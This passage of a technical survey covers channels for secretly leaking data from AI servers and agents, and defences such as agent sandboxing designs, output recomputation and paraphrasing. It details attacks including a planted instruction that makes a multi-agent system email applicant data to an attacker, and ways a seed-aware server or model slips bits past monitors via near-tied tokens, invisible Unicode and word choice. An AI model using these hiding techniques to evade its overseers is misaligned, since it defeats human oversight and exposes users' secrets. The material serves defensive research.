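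Some questions have exactly one correct answer, which a trusted program can check. For example, the prime factors of a large number may be very hard to find, but they are quick to check, and listing them in ascending order leaves only one way to present them. If the program releases only correct answers, the sender can choose only between giving the correct answer and failing. Each question then leaks at most one bit, and limiting failures lowers the average leak per question, as it does for late replies.

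An answer that a program can check is not always unique. A proof checker accepts any valid proof of a theorem, and a long proof can contain thousands of arbitrary choices that could carry hidden information. The operator can prevent this leak by running the checker inside the protected area and releasing only the verdict. The correct answer must also not depend on the secret, or even an honest assistant will reveal something about the secret by answering correctly.

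### Unique signatures and reverse firewalls

This idea also applies to digital signatures, which contain numbers that normally look random. A signer using the US standard algorithm can hide 255 bits or more in a signature's random number. A unique signature scheme has exactly one valid signature for each document and key, so the only choice left to a dishonest signer is whether to sign. BLS signatures, which Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham published in 2001, have this property.

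A repeatable signature is not necessarily unique. Some signers calculate the random number used in a signature from the document and the private key, so signing the same document twice gives the same result. But anyone checking the signature would also accept one made with a different number, so a dishonest signer can still choose the number freely.

Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz proposed the other approach, the cryptographic reverse firewall, in 2015. An ordinary firewall protects a computer from the network, whereas a reverse firewall protects the user from a computer that may be leaking. It replaces the sender's random choices with its own. In ElGamal encryption, for example, the sender picks a random number $r$ and encrypts a message $m$ as the pair $(g^r,\; m y^r)$, where $g$ and $y$ are public. A dishonest sender could choose $r$ so that the pair spells out part of the key.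 The firewall picks its own random number $s$ and multiplies:

$$(g^r \cdot g^s,\;\; m y^r \cdot y^s) = (g^{r+s},\;\; m y^{r+s})$$

The result is a normal encryption of the same message, and $r+s$ is random however the sender chose $r$. The firewall works without the private key, so it can't read the message.

A unique signature needs no extra machine, but it only works in schemes where each message has a single valid signature. A reverse firewall allows outputs that look random, but it needs a machine that the sender doesn't control and a scheme that lets an outsider change the randomness, which the US standard signature algorithm doesn't. Under both approaches, the sender can still pass information by choosing when to fail.

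### Oracles with short answers

Some researchers have proposed short answers as a safeguard against AI systems much more capable than people. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They worry less about stolen secrets than about an answer that manipulates people into releasing the system. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" can choose only from a list of answers that its operators believe are safe or, at the extreme, only between yes and no.

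For more open questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. That estimate could easily be wrong. They also warn that safe answers can combine into a dangerous one. Suppose the operators trust any five-bit answer, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they ask two oracles for five bits each. Each oracle can give only 32 answers, but together they can produce any of 1,024 messages, and nobody has checked that all of those are safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore prefer questions that split into parts, so that the operators can check each part before asking for the next.

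Hidden bits add up predictably, since two five-bit answers carry at most ten bits. But even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a diagnosis, though it is far too short to manipulate anyone.

### Narrow answers inside AI agents

Agent designers use fixed forms mainly to defend against planted instructions. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into a privileged model, which plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools.

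Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model when it needs something from untrusted text, such as a client's name from an email. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against the operator's policies before every tool call.

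FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, also labels its data but lets the planner adapt during a task. It hides untrusted results in variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading them. If the planner requires information about a hidden value, it queries a quarantined model and specifies the type of answer. Costa and colleagues rank the types by how much information they can carry, with a yes-or-no value lowest, then a choice from a fixed list, then free text. In one example, the planner has to find out whether any of three emails contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer limits the emails' influence on the planner to one bit, so a policy may allow the planner to act on it.

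The same types also limit leaks of secrets. If the hidden value is a client's record, a yes-or-no answer sent to an outsider reveals at most one bit about it. However, FIDES's labels don't keep a running total. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so 256 such answers could reveal a 256-bit key without any single answer appearing to carry more than one bit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about each source, which would allow a total. It also notes that tracking labels through a language model is still an open problem.

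Jacob and colleagues let only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list pass from the quarantined model to the privileged one. They chose these types because none can contain an instruction. The types can still carry a lot of information, since a 256-bit key is itself a whole number of up to 78 digits. Their shopping agent limits this fairly well, because it reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, or 6.9 bits. Their bug-fixing agent lets through much more. It passes on one of 52 bug categories, one of three sizes of fix and a list of code regions, each with a file number, one of eight roles, and a first and last line number. In a project with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines, each region can carry about 32 bits, so eight regions could hold a 256-bit key.

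### What the designers have proved

Costa and colleagues proved that FIDES's method can enforce explicit secrecy, a property that rules out copying secret data into a public place. An assistant can still reveal a secret through its decisions under this property. For example, if it contacts the supplier only when the medical fact is true, the supplier learns the fact even though no data was copied. Noninterference would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues judged it too restrictive because, in effect, the agent could never call a publicly visible tool after reading a secret. Their proof also doesn't cover leaks through timing or packet lengths.

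CaMeL tracks some leaks through decisions but has no comparable proof, and in *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in its tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the program changes it because of a secret, but not if the program leaves it unchanged because of a secret, even though an unchanged variable can reveal just as much. If a program uses such a variable to decide whether to send an email, the recipient can learn whether an account balance is above a certain amount.

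The other gap is that CaMeL retries failed plans in a loop outside the part that tracks information. Whether a security check blocks an attempt can depend on the secret, so each attempt can leak a bit, and 256 attempts could leak the key. Errors within a plan are a related problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL can't offer strong guarantees about information flow while its version of Python lets errors change which code runs next.

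Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to close these gaps. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running, and verified the proof with the proof checker Lean. This means secrets can't affect the public results of a run, except through whether the run finishes. That exception can still leak one bit per run, so an operator has to limit the number of runs.

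In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The agent that read the database and the agent coordinating the work both treated the result as untrusted data. But the coordinator put it in a message to a third agent, which took the whole message as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They argue that outside data then can't add a step to the overall plan.

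Outside data can still affect which of the planned steps the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it with fake buttons that lead an agent down a dangerous route in its own plan. A plan written in advance is a list of possible routes, so the fixed-list limit applies. A plan with ten yes-or-no branches has at most 1,024 routes, so the choice of route carries at most ten bits, whether an outsider is influencing the agent or the agent is leaking a secret. Loops can add many more routes. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks a plan for forbidden routes before any tool runs, but it assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so an operator would have to cap the repetitions to count the bits.

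### What the restrictions cost

These designs stop nearly all the attacks in standard tests, but agents using them often complete fewer tasks. In the table, the CaMeL row compares Garby and colleagues' measurements of the system with its policy checks off and on. The other rows compare an unprotected agent with a protected one.

| Design and model | Task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
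| FIDES, GPT-4o | Office work | 75% | 59% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Slack messages | 93% | 48% |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Banking | 67% | 38% |
| Jacob and colleagues, GPT-4o | Shopping | 22% | 22% |
| Jacob and colleagues, GPT-4o | Scheduling meetings | 90% | 91% |
| Jacob and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Fixing software bugs | 68% | 45% |

The last three rows are the best evidence on narrow types, because Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their main tests. Narrow types did not measurably reduce performance when a few scores or time slots could hold all the relevant information, but they reduced it greatly when the details of a bug report mattered. Narrow types stopped every attack in all three tests, including one that had succeeded 99% of the time against the unprotected bug-fixing agent.

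Newer models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL, without any policies, lowered success on a set of professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data lowered those two models' success by less than one additional point. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports less favourable results for CaMeL. In its tests, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw let four attacks through and completed 59. The comparison required adapting CaMeL's software, which may account for some of the difference.

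In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair, because in practice an unprotected agent has to ask a person before doing anything consequential. When they allowed no human approvals, an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24% of tasks, FIDES completed 50%, and PRUDENTIA, their extension of FIDES that tells the planner about the policies in advance, completed 59%. Human approval is also a weak defence against hidden messages, because someone who approves a booking sees a reasonable appointment even if the assistant chose the time to signal a diagnosis.

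Much of the lost usefulness comes from label creep, the spread of "secret" labels to everything an agent produces after reading a secret, and from there to other agents. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks to see whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent this. Connecting agents directly and keeping the sensitive tools with a few of them helped, but no arrangement solved the problem. They conclude that such systems need a controlled way to remove labels. A narrow output type is one way to do this, and it leaks at most $\log_2 N$ bits each time, a limit known in advance.

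### When the work needs free text

The obvious objection to fixed forms is that people use language models because they want flexible answers, and the bug-fixing result supports it. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the natural-language detail in real bug reports, and they needed considerable testing to find a set of fields that worked at all. *Twin Agent* (2026) adds that a plan written in advance is less suitable for long projects such as software engineering, because the agent has to keep checking results and changing its approach.

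However, only the step that touches the secret has to be narrow. Suppose one component reads the secret $X$ and passes on a value $Z$ from a list of $N$. A separate model that has never seen the secret then uses $Z$ to write the reply $Y$ in free text. The reply can't contain more information about the secret than the model received:

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z) \le \log_2 N$$

The example assistant could work this way. It uses the key only to open records, which a conventional program can do without showing the key to any model. A second component reads the client's record and selects one of four appointment types, which carries at most two bits. The model that writes to the client receives only the appointment type and can produce 500 tokens of unrestricted text. A compromised server running that model could hide bits in the reply, but it would not have the key or the record to hide there. This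 holds only if the writing model has no other route to the secrets, such as shared memory or a noticeable delay while the second component selects the type.

Two bits are still enough to reveal the medical fact. If the choice of appointment follows a simple rule, the operator can have a conventional program apply it instead of a model. The type of appointment may still hint at the diagnosis, but only as much as the rule requires, and the operator can read the rule and decide whether that is acceptable.

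This approach fails when the secret is the subject of the text. A doctor who asks for a summary of a client's history needs prose from a model that has read the record, and any list of replies long enough to be useful would also be long enough to reveal a diagnosis. The operator can still keep the key and other clients' records away from that model, and send the summary only to someone entitled to read the whole record.

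## Recomputing outputs to check them

A summary of a client's history has to be free text, and it can be written in many acceptable ways. But an operator who knows the model, the prompt and the seed can recompute almost exactly the version an honest server would send. Comparing that version with the actual reply constrains a compromised server far more than checking word frequencies does.

### How the check works

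*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a system for protecting model weights, but the same steps apply to any secret:

1. A trusted gateway logs each prompt, reply and seed, along with the versions of the model and the software.
2. A separate trusted machine picks a random sample of the logged replies and recomputes them with a clean copy of the model.
3. The machine scores how well each token matches its own result, and the security team investigates poor scores.

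The trusted machine processes the prompt and the logged reply together in a single pass, which gives the model's probabilities at every position based on the tokens the server actually sent. It then applies the seed at each position, so one mismatch doesn't cause others. If the machine wrote its own reply from start to finish, one differing token could make everything after it differ too, even if the server was honest. The paper estimates that checking a reply is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as writing it, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time.

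Checking only a sample reduces the computation further. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, checking about 460 at random gives a 99% chance of including at least one of them. This may be enough to protect model weights, which take an enormous number of replies to steal, but not small secrets. If the operator checks one reply in 100, a server could put the whole 256-bit key in a single reply with a 99% chance that nobody checks it. To protect the key or the medical fact, the trusted machine has to check every reply before the customer receives it. The paper mentions this option, in which the server regenerates any reply that fails.

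The system assumes that the gateway logs everything that leaves, that nobody can alter the logs, and that the server can't predict the sample or leak data through timing. It also assumes that an attacker can't choose the seed or keep retrying until a convenient one comes up. Since the trusted machine needs the exact prompt, it has to hold the key and the medical fact. The paper suggests restricting the machine's output to a verdict on each reply, so that information doesn't leak through it too.

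### Why a few tokens stay open

An honest server and the trusted machine can disagree because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it gets 1.00, because each small number disappears in the rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. A model's scores are sums of many numbers, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software and the batch (the group of requests the server processes together).

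These differences are tiny, but they can change a token when two candidates are almost tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one score moved from 24.625 to 24.5. This reversed the order of two tokens, and the rest of the text then diverged. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different replies.

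The number of open tokens depends on the set-up. In *DiFR*'s tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B, nearly every token from the server matched the trusted machine's when both used the same hardware and software. The match rate fell to 97% when the server used an older type of graphics processor, and to 95% when it used different software. For two smaller models, it stayed at about 99% throughout. A high match rate is not strong evidence of honesty, because many positions have only one likely token. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched.

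The operator needs a way to tell rounding differences from deliberate changes. If it simply tolerated mismatches in up to 2% of tokens, the sender could put any token it liked in those positions. With a vocabulary of 100,000, those tokens would carry an average of 0.33 bits per token of the reply, and the choice of positions could carry another 0.14 bits per token. A 500-token reply could therefore hide about 237 bits, nearly the whole key.

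### Scoring a mismatch

Token-DiFR, the score that *DiFR* introduced, does this for models that use the Gumbel-max trick. The trusted machine uses the seed to recreate the random noise, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the model's scores. The token with the highest total is the one that the server should have sent. If $\ell$ is a token's score, $g$ its noise and $T$ the temperature, the gap between the expected token $\hat t$ and the token actually sent, $t^*$, is

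$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

The table applies this to the four-token vocabulary used earlier, at temperature 1 and with one possible set of noise values:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 2.50 | 1.35 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Noise from the seed | 0.10 | 1.24 | −0.30 | 0.80 |
| Total | 2.60 | 2.59 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
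| Gap | 0 | 0.01 | 1.90 | 2.80 |

The server should send token 1. If it sends token 2, the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it sends token 3, the gap is 1.90, which rounding is very unlikely to explain.

The trusted machine can also convert the gap into a probability. If rounding shifts the gap by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.02, the shift has a 31% chance of being large enough to put token 2 ahead. Putting token 3 ahead would take a shift of 95 standard deviations. The method also works for inverse transform sampling, where the trusted machine measures how close the random point on the line is to the stretch belonging to the token the server sent.

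Checks that look only at a model's internal activations can't replace this score. A server could write any text, run the model on it and report activations that match perfectly. Such a check shows that the activations fit the text, but not that the model generated it.

### Three theorems on the remaining bits

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives three theorems that limit how much information a server can hide while passing the check. In Theorem 5.1, the receiver may know the seed. The operator calculates the probability that an honest server would send each reply, given the seed and the effects of rounding, and rejects any reply whose surprisal is above $\tau$ bits per token. Since probabilities can't sum to more than 1, at most $2^{\ell\tau}$ replies of $\ell$ tokens can pass, so the sender can hide at most $\tau$ bits per token. The limit is the same as for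 a fixed list of replies, except that here the list changes with every prompt and seed.

The theorem also limits the false-positive rate, but that limit is useless in practice. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the false-positive rate is at most

$$\alpha = \left(\frac{V}{2^{\tau}}\right)^{\ell}$$

With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a threshold of one bit and a 500-token reply, the formula gives $50{,}000^{500}$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this value gives the operator no information. It falls below 1 only when $\tau$ is above 16.6 bits, and at that threshold the sender could use any token. The operator therefore has to measure the false-positive rate on innocent replies.

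Theorem 5.3 uses a simpler model, in which each position has one acceptable token, except that with probability $p$ it has $q$ of them. From its experiments, the paper suggests $p = 0.02$ and $q = 2$. The limit is then

$$(p + \delta)\log_2 q \approx 0.02 \text{ bits per token}$$

where $\delta$ is now a small allowance for chance. At this rate, a 500-token reply can hide about ten bits, and the key takes 26 replies. The theorem assumes that the receiver doesn't know the seed, that the seed contains more bits than the reply could, and that the noise for each token depends on the tokens before it. It also assumes that the sender has time to explore only a limited number of continuations. Otherwise, it could search for a reply with unusually many open positions.

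A direct count gives a similar result without the assumptions about searching and the receiver's knowledge. On average, each acceptable beginning has $0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 2 = 1.02$ acceptable next tokens. The average number of acceptable 500-token replies is therefore $1.02^{500}$, or about 20,000, enough to hide 14.3 bits. The assumption that only 2% of positions are open matters more. The paper acknowledges that an attacker might find prompts with more open positions, or that open positions might cluster in ways the model leaves out.

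Theorem 5.2 restricts the sender further. The server has to commit to each token before it gets the noise for the next one, so it can't look ahead. This should give a lower limit, but the printed formula is

$$\log_2 q - h(1-p) - (1-p)\log_2(q-1)$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a two-way choice. With the same values of $p$ and $q$, it gives 0.86 bits per token, 43 times the limit in Theorem 5.3. The formula can't be right. If no tokens were open, it would still allow one bit per token, and if half of them were open, it would allow none.

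The error comes from a formula in the paper's appendix for a channel that sometimes replaces a symbol with a different one. The proof treats the 98% of tokens that the sender can't control as such replacements. But a two-symbol channel that is wrong 98% of the time is almost perfect, because the receiver can reverse every symbol. A token the sender can't control would match the intended one about half the time by chance, so the error rate should be 49%. With that rate, the formula gives $1 - h(0.49)$, or about 0.0003 bits per token, and the key would take nearly 900,000 tokens. This assumes that every token the sender can't control looks like a coin flip to the receiver, which is not true of real text. The safer figure is 0.02 bits per token, since any sender that meets the conditions of Theorem 5.2 also meets those of Theorem 5.3.

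### What the first experiments found

The paper tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using up to 500 tokens per answer. The trusted machine classified a token as safe if its score was above a threshold. It classified a token with a lower score as suspicious if the token was among the model's leading candidates before the noise was added, and as dangerous otherwise. The paper then added up the bits that a sender could hide without being caught, counting three bits for a suspicious token when there were eight leading candidates.

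For Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the original capacity remained. The earlier estimate that stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one is based on this figure. The estimate assumes that the site sends out a terabyte of text a day.

Even 0.5% of the original capacity can be enough to leak a small secret. If that capacity is about 16 bits per token, as the paper's appendix suggests, about 0.08 bits per token remain, or 40 bits per 500-token reply, so seven replies could carry the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the remainder at about 0.1 bits per token and calculates that a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors running at full capacity could still leak a terabyte in under three days if the attacker controlled all the output.

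The paper's total also omits the information that could be hidden in the positions of suspicious tokens. The paper allowed up to 0.5% of tokens to be suspicious, and its total counts only the information each of those tokens could carry. The choice of positions could carry up to another 0.045 bits per token, or 23 bits per reply.

The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. The abstract gives a rate below $10^{-2}$, or 1%, while the introduction gives $10^{-2}\%$, a hundred times lower. The paper's graphs show false positives as percentages, so the abstract may be missing a percent sign. The rate applies to single tokens, so if errors are independent, a rate of 0.01% would flag about 5% of innocent 500-token replies, while a rate of 1% would flag over 99%.

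### Building up evidence over many replies

The paper leaves the operator to decide how to combine token scores into an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. They tested it on four models using streams of 250 replies drawn at random from a recorded set. The alarm went off in 98.4% of innocent streams for one model and in all of them for the other three.

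The same rule never caught a sender that didn't know the seed. Such a sender can see the model's scores but not the noise, so it can't tell which token the trusted machine will pick. The sender used only tokens near the top of the model's list, which this rule classes as suspicious at worst. In innocent replies, the noise sometimes picks a token far down the list, and if rounding causes a mismatch there, the rule classes the token as dangerous.

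Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed a test that combines weak evidence from many replies. It measures the gap between the two leading totals at each mismatch. Rounding rarely causes a mismatch when the gap is large, so a reply with such a mismatch is more suspicious. For each reply, the test records whether any mismatch has a gap at or above each of seven thresholds.

The operator first needs a period when the server is known to be honest. In the experiments, 125 innocent replies set the thresholds, and another 125 gave a cautious upper estimate of how often an innocent reply would trigger each one. The test then works like a series of bets that the server is triggering a threshold too often. If $q$ is the estimated innocent rate and $\lambda$ the size of the bet, each reply multiplies the evidence by

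$$1 + \lambda(A - q)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the reply triggers the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose $q$ is 10% and $\lambda$ is 5. A reply that triggers the threshold multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and one that doesn't halves it. If innocent replies trigger it 10% of the time, the average factor is $0.1 \times 5.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. If half the replies trigger it, the evidence typically grows 200-fold in about 11 replies. The size of each bet depends only on earlier replies.

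The evidence starts at 1, and the alarm goes off when the average over the seven thresholds reaches 200. In a series of fair bets, the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 200 is at most 0.5%, however long the series lasts. The estimates of the innocent rates also have up to a 0.5% chance of being too low. The total risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, even if the operator checks after every reply and never stops.

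This guarantee holds only if the prompts and the serving system stay similar to those used to estimate the innocent rates. Customers who start sending unusual prompts could cause false alarms. If the server was already compromised during calibration, the test would treat its behaviour as normal.

No innocent stream triggered the alarm. The table shows some of the results for dishonest servers, along with the number of 500-token replies that would carry the assistant's key at each rate:

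| Model | Sender knows the seed | Hidden bits per token | Streams caught | Median replies to alarm | Replies to send the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 0.10 | 100% | 6 | 5 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | No | 0.16 | 100% | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.18 | 100% | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | No | 0.12 | 100% | 14 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.047 | 100% | 30 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.026 | 100% | 85 | 20 |
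| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 0.030 | 0% | – | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 0.0165 | 0% | – | 32 |

A sender that knows the seed can deviate only where the leading totals are nearly tied, so its changes look like rounding differences. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test missed this sender at every rate tried. At 0.0165 bits per token, sending the key takes only about 15,500 tokens. OLMoE-1B-7B was almost as hard to protect, and the test caught 1.7% of streams at 0.046 bits per token. In both models, innocent mismatches are more common when the leading totals are far apart, which makes deliberate ones harder to notice.

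Even where the test caught every stream, the key could have leaked before the test typically raised an alarm. This comparison is approximate because the innocent test replies averaged only 210 to 450 tokens. At all of these rates, a single 500-token reply could carry the medical fact.

The test is also unsuited to catching one very bad reply. With 125 calibration replies, it assumes that innocent replies trigger each threshold at least 5.6% of the time, even if none ever did. Because of this and a cap on the size of the bets, one reply can multiply the evidence by at most about nine, so reaching 200 takes at least three replies. A server that spelled out the whole key in one reply would not trigger the alarm. An operator therefore also needs a check on individual replies, such as the one Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues describe in a companion paper.

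### Bit-exact inference

If honest runs always gave bit-for-bit identical results, the operator could reject every mismatch. Each prompt and seed would then have exactly one acceptable reply, and a compromised server could only send that reply or fail the check.

Recomputing an output to check it requires that a request's result not depend on the other requests in its batch. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a server changed the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The two common serving programs they tested, vLLM and SGLang, have settings that prevent this by fixing how the computer does each calculation, but with these settings each token took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed a reproducible result could slow the others in its batch. With one such request among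 11, the whole batch's output rate fell by 56%.

Newer methods add much less overhead. Xin and colleagues kept the fast calculations and fixed only the choices that depend on the batch, reducing the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal. Qi and colleagues fixed the shape of the batch, filling any gaps with empty space. This added less than 1% to the response time compared with ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. However, their guarantee applies only to a fixed batch size and a model that always takes the most likely token, although they expect it to extend to sampling with a seed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that a large model can have exact calculations built in from the start, with negligible overhead when writing text. Overhead is therefore no longer a strong reason to tolerate mismatches.

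The need for matching hardware can be a bigger obstacle. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that an auditor who repeats a correct computation on a different processor may not get exactly the same result. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) exactly reproduced results from several types of Nvidia processor by using software that imitates their rounding. The server can keep its fast settings if it records enough about each run and avoids operations whose order can vary unpredictably.

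Relying on an untrusted server's records creates another risk. A server that chooses which requests to process together could try different batches until one resolves a near-tie in an attacker's favor, then truthfully report that batch. The trusted machine would reproduce the result and find nothing wrong. The operator can prevent this by having a trusted device assign the batches, or by using a method whose results don't depend on how requests are batched.

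Speculative decoding adds choices that a server could abuse. In one common version, the large model can accept a guessed token, reject and replace it, or add an extra token after accepting all the guesses. *DiFR* proposes that the server record which of these happened, so that the trusted machine can repeat the step. But a dishonest server could falsify the record, and some versions of speculative decoding accept any guess that is likely enough. The operator would also have to check the guessing model. Neither *DiFR* nor the work on model weights tested a system that uses speculative decoding.

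### When the model is the sender

Recomputation can show that a server ran the right model and did not tamper with its output, but not that the output is free of hidden messages. If the model has learned a code or is following instructions hidden in a document, a clean copy reproduces the same message. The gap is then zero at every token, and bit-exact inference does not help detect the message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* excludes from its scope models that leak data as part of their intended behaviour.

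The check helps if an attacker has replaced the model on the server but not the trusted copy. *DiFR* reliably detected a heavily compressed version of a model from about 300 tokens of output, so the check would probably also detect a substitute trained to leak secrets if it changed many tokens. If the model learned to leak secrets before the operator made the trusted copy, the copy learned it too, and the check wouldn't detect the leak.

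Bit-exact inference makes the noninterference test described earlier more precise. If the operator changes only the medical fact, any difference in the reply must then come from the fact and not from rounding, although that difference may still be legitimate.

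## Rewriting outputs to remove hidden messages

An operator can also change each reply before the customer sees it. Unlike recomputation, this can disrupt a code that the model itself has learned, and the operator doesn't need to know the code.

### Active wardens

In the prisoners' problem, an active warden alters the letters he passes on. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* describes how US postal censors did this during the Second World War, deleting the X's that lovers put in letters, moving the hands of watches and rewording telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wired back, "is father dead or deceased?" An honest reader would hardly have noticed the change, but it had apparently disrupted a code.

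Anderson argues that a warden can close a channel completely if he understands the traffic at least as well as the prisoners do, and if the hidden information separates cleanly from the legitimate content. The second condition often fails. If Alice can add some noise to a picture without spoiling it, the warden can add as much, but he doesn't know which part of her noise carries the message, so he can only slow the channel down.

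In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) built a warden into a network firewall. Their rule, "minimal requisite fidelity", is to keep only as much precision as the legitimate user needs. For example, if a customer needs the distance to a clinic to the nearest tenth of a kilometre, the warden would round 4.2173906 km to 4.2 km.

The rule works best for formats with exact definitions, such as network protocols. Some bits in a packet's header have no assigned use, so the warden can set them all to zero without harming anyone. Fisk and colleagues concluded that a warden can eliminate certain channels in such formats. For pictures, how much the warden can change depends on what people can see. A reply in English has both kinds of content, because exact rules cover its characters but not which differences in wording matter to a reader.

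### Removing invisible characters

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of the 235 Unicode control and format characters tested had no visible effect. Each character chosen freely from those 130 carries seven bits, so 37 characters could hold the assistant's 256-bit key in a reply that looks normal. If the operator deletes all such characters, the customer receives the same text whatever the sender inserted, so the channel's capacity is zero.

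This kind of cleaning does little damage. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) studied it as a way to protect AI-text detectors from tampering. They inserted invisible characters into documents, and their cleaning program restored 97% of the documents byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because the program had also standardised some of the original characters.

Look-alike letters are harder to clean up. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a", so each choice between them can carry one bit. Shill and Nandi's table of 47 look-alike pairs reversed 62% of such substitutions, while Unicode's full list reversed 98%. The substitutions that remain could still carry a message. For replies in English, it is safer to allow only a short list of characters and delete or replace everything else.

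Other languages need some of the invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Chapter 23* explains that they can control line breaks, letter shapes and text direction, which matters when a reply mixes Arabic with English. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* that software display a visible symbol wherever an invisible character is out of place.

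Their proposal would not close the channel. A variation selector is an invisible character that selects a particular form of the character before it. If that form doesn't exist, software following the proposal would still show the ordinary character and hide the selector. Unicode has 256 numbered selectors, so a selector after each letter could carry eight bits, and the selectors after 32 letters could hold the key. The operator therefore has to delete every selector that isn't part of an officially listed combination.

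### What paraphrasing leaves behind

Cleaning can't remove a message hidden in the choice of words. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in their documents with synonyms, their cleaning program restored none of the original words. Nothing about the word "begin" shows that the sender chose it over "start". To remove such a message, the operator needs a second model to paraphrase the reply.

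An ideal paraphraser would turn all drafts with the same meaning into the same canonical text. If the draft could have any of $K$ meanings, the reply could then carry at most $\log_2 K$ hidden bits. Suppose the assistant can offer any of eight appointments, give any of four reasons for its choice and add any of four reminders. The draft then has 128 possible meanings, so each reply can carry at most seven bits and the key would take 37 replies. If the paraphraser also keeps the three parts in their original order, the order adds 2.6 bits and the key takes 27 replies.

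Real paraphrasers let some of the original wording influence the result. If $X$ is the secret, $M$ the meaning of the draft and $Y$ the rewritten reply, the total leak is limited by

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;M) + I(X;Y|M)$$

The first term is the information in the meaning, which a faithful paraphraser has to preserve. The second is any information in the wording that survives paraphrasing. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that a code based on choices above the level of wording survived paraphrasing better than one based on keywords, though a paraphraser that knew the strategy could remove much of the message.

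### An early measurement

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. In most of their tests, GPT-4 wrote answers containing hidden messages, and the weaker GPT-3.5 paraphrased those answers. One code used sixteen different opening sentences, another had the model state an age, and a third hid the message in invented acronyms. They also tried a paraphraser that saw the user's question and kept only what was relevant to that question.

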